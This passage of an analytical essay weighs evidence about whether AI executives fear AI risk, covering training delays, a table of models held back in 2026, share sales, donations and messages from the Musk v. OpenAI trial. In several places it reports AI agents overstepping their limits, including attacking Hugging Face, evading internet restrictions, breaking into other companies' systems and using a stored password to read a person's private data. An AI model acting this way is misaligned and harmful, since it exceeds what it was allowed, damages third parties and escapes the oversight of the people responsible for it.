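Investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks, which also makes it harder to interpret the share price as their reaction to it. WPXI reported that the shares rose $14.57 to $106.45 on the day of the essay, so they must have closed at $91.88 on the previous trading day. That was already 11% above the $82.79 that IBTimes UK gives for 25 November. Tech Trenches adds that the index provider MSCI was including the stock in its global indexes at that Monday's close, which forced some funds to buy. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and 15.9% by the end of the day.

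Even so, the delay did Amodei no visible financial harm. The day's rise added more than $3 billion to the value of his stake, based on the holdings reported at the listing. Any harm to him from the delay came later or took another form, such as a lost lead.

#### Dates that outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough and which work counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. The blog's author still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

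An invented example shows how much the objection matters. Suppose a worried leader would postpone a run 30% of the time and an unworried one 5% of the time. A delay that outsiders could verify would then be 6 times as likely under a worried leader as under an unworried one. If leaders who had postponed nothing still announced a delay 5% of the time, an announcement would be only 3.4 times as likely under a worried leader. If they did so 20% of the time, it would be only 1.8 times as likely. The lower rate of false claims is more realistic for Anthropic because lying to investors carries legal risk.

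Outside evaluators with employee-level access could settle the matter by checking the internal schedule. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic until 29 October, so such access is possible, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

#### How the delay does on the tests

Amodei probably had wide freedom to order the delay, because Anthropic's executives run its training and its investors had no veto. The delay had a real commercial cost, though the company could easily afford it. The timing was awkward, since Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when its revenue growth slowed.

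Amodei also faced pressure to slow down. OpenAI had already delayed models, and many AI researchers had asked for a way to slow the industry. Democrats had just won Congress, which made safety laws more likely, as The Business Times notes. Even a chief executive who did not fear catastrophe might have wanted to look responsible before legislators wrote those laws. The delay is moderate evidence that Amodei is worried, and the transfer of senior staff strengthens that evidence somewhat.

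### The models and training runs held back in 2026

| Period | What the company held back | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Liability for hacking, White House pressure, scarce computing power |
| Early summer | Anthropic: all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks | Export controls |
| Early summer | OpenAI: full release of GPT-5.6 | Pressure from officials |
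| July and August | OpenAI: training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic: some training of unreleased models | Break-ins during security tests |
| August | Anthropic: release of "Model 2" | Possible use inside the company |
| By September | Meta: launch of a Muse model | A break-in during a security test |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that evaded internet restrictions |
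| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An unreliable product, and the rule on safety decisions in its charter |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Fear of theft, scarce computing power, expected legislation |

#### Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not offer them to ordinary customers until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, about 50 partners could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in software. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic judged that by October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Ordinary customers went without Mythos for about half of the eight months it took a competitor to come close on that skill.

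Amodei gave the estimate in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic. The post listed nine decisions that Amodei said had cost the company money but made AI safer. Others were strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic, and support for California's SB 53 safety law. A list a chief executive compiles in his own defence will leave out the occasions when he chose speed, so it shows that Anthropic has made sacrifices but not how often.

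Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was a way to advertise a powerful model, or to hide a shortage of computing power to serve it. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz took Anthropic at its word. He argued that the company had publicly demonstrated many software flaws and won the cooperation of the biggest technology and security firms, and that a bluff would quickly have backfired. The choice of partners also counts against the shortage theory. If Anthropic had only been short of computing power, it could have sold access to the highest bidders, but it gave access to firms that could repair widely used software.

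The White House later asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, so the first months of restricted access are better evidence of Amodei's views than the last ones. But they are evidence of a fairly specific belief about near-term harm. Even a chief executive who thought human extinction impossible would have had good reason to wait, because if Anthropic had sold Mythos to the public, criminals could have used it to attack hospitals and banks within days, and the victims could have sued.

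#### OpenAI and Meta

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. In late September it stopped further training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

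OpenAI's researchers then raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 28 September the company halted the model's rollout. It said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so Altman had a commercial reason to wait. OpenAI's safety committee could also have stopped the release without him. OpenAI lost a flagship product, but the decision is weak evidence of Altman's own beliefs about risk.

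Zuckerberg controls Meta, so no one inside the company could have forced him to delay a Muse model. That makes the delay better evidence of his beliefs than it would be for a chief executive with less control, but outsiders can still conclude little from it because they don't know how long it lasted or what Meta lost by it. He also mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and an example of voluntary caution helps that argument. Meta had also disclosed in August that Muse had broken into another company's systems during a test.

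#### Weighing the other explanations

Apart from the chief executive's beliefs, incidents are the best explanation for most of the summer's pauses. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic described four models that had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of these models used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and then read a person's private data.

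Almost any chief executive would pause to find the fault after such an incident. If a worried one would do so with probability 0.95 and an unworried one with probability 0.70, a pause raises the odds that the executive is worried by a factor of less than 1.4. Incidents don't always lead to pauses, though. KTVU's list includes break-ins by Google's Gemini at three companies in May. Google disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, and is not known to have stopped training because of them. Anthropic's later delay of pretraining is more informative, partly because Amodei denied that an incident had caused it.

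Liability and regulation give companies similar reasons to pause. If a company kept running the same tests after a break-in, future plaintiffs would have an easy case against it. Government pressure already explains the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the delay to GPT-5.6, so neither is evidence of what the companies' chief executives believe about risk.

Reputation is harder to assess. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's warnings keep coming in the same weeks as its product launches and financing, though it admits it cannot prove that anyone timed them. But Anthropic launched a model, raised money or filed for its listing in most months of 2026, so a warning on almost any date would have fallen near one of these events. Anthropic's critics would have a stronger case if they could show that warnings were more frequent just before share sales than at other times.

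Scarce computing power may explain part of the restraint at Anthropic. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes how a company without enough capacity must limit usage, turn new customers away or buy more expensive computers. Postponing a training run eases the shortage. Anthropic expected its SpaceX computers to reach full capacity only in December, so a run that began in January would have had more machines available. No published document shows that computing capacity influenced the decision. The explanation would become more plausible if Anthropic's spending on short-term computing fell sharply in the last quarter of 2026.

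A company can also hold a model back from customers and still use it to speed up its own research. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", stronger than its released models, and said it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence if rivals slowed down and it did not pause internally. Someone who feared AI that builds its successors would worry more about internal use than about sales. Unlike the 14-day rule, withholding Model 2 from customers does not restrict internal use.

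### What finance managers did with their own homes

After the financial crisis, many people suspected that bankers had sold mortgage securities knowing the housing market would crash. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what these bankers did with their own money.

"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" examined the homes bought and sold by about 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of turning mortgages into securities. It took the managers' names from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and their transactions from public property records. It compared them with similar numbers of stock analysts who followed large companies outside home-building and lawyers who did not specialise in property. Both groups were also well paid and educated, but their jobs gave them no special knowledge of mortgages.

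A manager who foresaw the crash could have sold at a good price and then rented or moved somewhere cheaper, and one who only suspected trouble could have avoided buying a second home. On average, the managers instead bought second homes and moved to more expensive homes from 2004 to 2006, especially in Southern California, where prices were rising faster than around New York. According to a passage Kling quotes in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, their homes performed significantly worse as investments, and differences in interest rates did not explain their purchases. In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues also found that property lawyers had done better than the managers.

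The managers therefore seem to have believed in the market they were helping to inflate. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Ing-Haw Cheng suggested that they may have been caught up in the hype.

The study describes the average manager, so a few may have seen the crash coming, and it does not cover the chief executives. A manager could also have known that risky mortgages would fail without expecting prices to fall everywhere, a distinction made in Mortgage News Daily's *Study Suggests Mortgage Market Insiders Just as Oblivious to Housing Crash*. People choose homes for schools and families as well as for profit, and large bonuses may have encouraged the managers to buy bigger houses whatever they expected prices to do. The comparison groups control for family reasons better than for bonuses.

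Researchers could not easily repeat the study with AI leaders. There are so few that one person's divorce or tax bill could determine the result. And while a homeowner who foresees a crash can avoid the loss by selling, no sale would protect someone who foresees human extinction, so that person's private finances might look much like an unworried person's.

### Share sales, giving and shelters

Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the November listing, which brought Amodei about $280.4 million before costs, IBTimes UK reports. The identical amounts suggest a joint plan rather than each founder's own forecast. Founders also sell shares at almost every large listing, to pay tax or because nearly all their wealth is in one company. So the sale may not mean that Amodei expects the AI business to collapse, or that he wants to spend money while he can.

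Economic theory suggests a slightly better test, which is how much someone saves. Someone who expects to die soon has less reason to save, and so does someone who expects AI to make everybody rich. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* to argue that either expectation, if widespread, would raise interest rates. Heavy spending by an individual therefore wouldn't show which outcome they expected, and billionaires cannot spend most of their money anyway.

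Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Having no equity removed one motive to move quickly, but he had invested in other companies that stood to gain from AI's growth, such as the fusion developer Helion. A chief executive can also want power or fame.

Gifts can be more informative, particularly old ones. In January 2015, before he had an AI company, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe. He was under no obligation to give, and few business leaders took the subject seriously then. But the gift was less than a tenth of 1% of his fortune at the time, so it is better evidence that he was interested in the danger than of how large he thought it was.

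In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This would cost them an enormous amount, but someone who is not afraid of AI might make the same pledge in order to cure diseases. The pledge also means the founders can do more good by making Anthropic more valuable. Where and when they give the money will be better evidence of their beliefs about risk. A donor who expects a catastrophe within a few years should spend quickly on preventing it rather than set up a foundation to last a century.

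Some leaders have prepared for disaster. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. The threats he named included a hostile AI, a man-made virus and nuclear war. Gas masks would help more against a virus than against a superintelligence, so the supplies are poor evidence of his beliefs about AI in particular. In a roughly comparable case, Wired reported in 2023 that Zuckerberg was building a large underground shelter at his estate in Hawaii. He has dismissed predictions of an AI catastrophe, so wealthy people evidently build shelters for other reasons.

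### Private messages from *Musk v. OpenAI*

People are often franker in private than in public, and Musk's failed lawsuit put thousands of pages of OpenAI's internal documents before a court. The most useful kind is a diary like Greg Brockman's, which he wasn't writing to impress a reader. In 2017 he wondered whether OpenAI really wanted to help Musk gain "control of the AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI trial* quotes an entry in which he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He was taking powerful AI seriously years before ChatGPT, when that won him little public credit. But the entries are about who should control it, and he may have cared about that because he feared AI or because he wanted to run the company that builds it.

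The emails also show that a company's investments can mislead outsiders about what its executives believe. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", but Microsoft still became OpenAI's main backer, partly because its executives worried about losing the business to Amazon.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati had taken part in the dispute that led to Altman's dismissal, but if she is right, he acted on his own initiative to avoid a precaution, which counts against him more than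 an ordinary release does. However, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of one already on sale, and he could have thought it harmless while still fearing much stronger systems.

Musk warned the jury about killer robots until Judge Gonzalez Rogers told him, "It's enough." SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know That AI* (2026) suggests that he may have done so to help his case, since OpenAI's alleged betrayal looks worse if AI is more dangerous. His similar warnings from 2014 are better evidence of his beliefs because they predate the lawsuit. In early 2025, he texted Zuckerberg to propose a joint bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. The text shows that he wanted the technology, but not whether he wanted it for safety, for profit or to spite Altman.

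Lawyers chose which messages the jury saw, and they were looking for broken promises rather than estimates of risk. Most of the documents are also several years old. No comparable collection exists for Anthropic, but a leaked draft bill shows a little of what the company sought in private. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic promoted the draft to Congress before Amodei's November essay. Under the reported draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules, whereas in November Amodei wanted states to be free to go further. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state laws. The draft is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic was prepared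 to accept in October, when Republicans still controlled Congress, but weaker evidence of what Amodei wanted, because the company's lobbyists had to write something that might pass.
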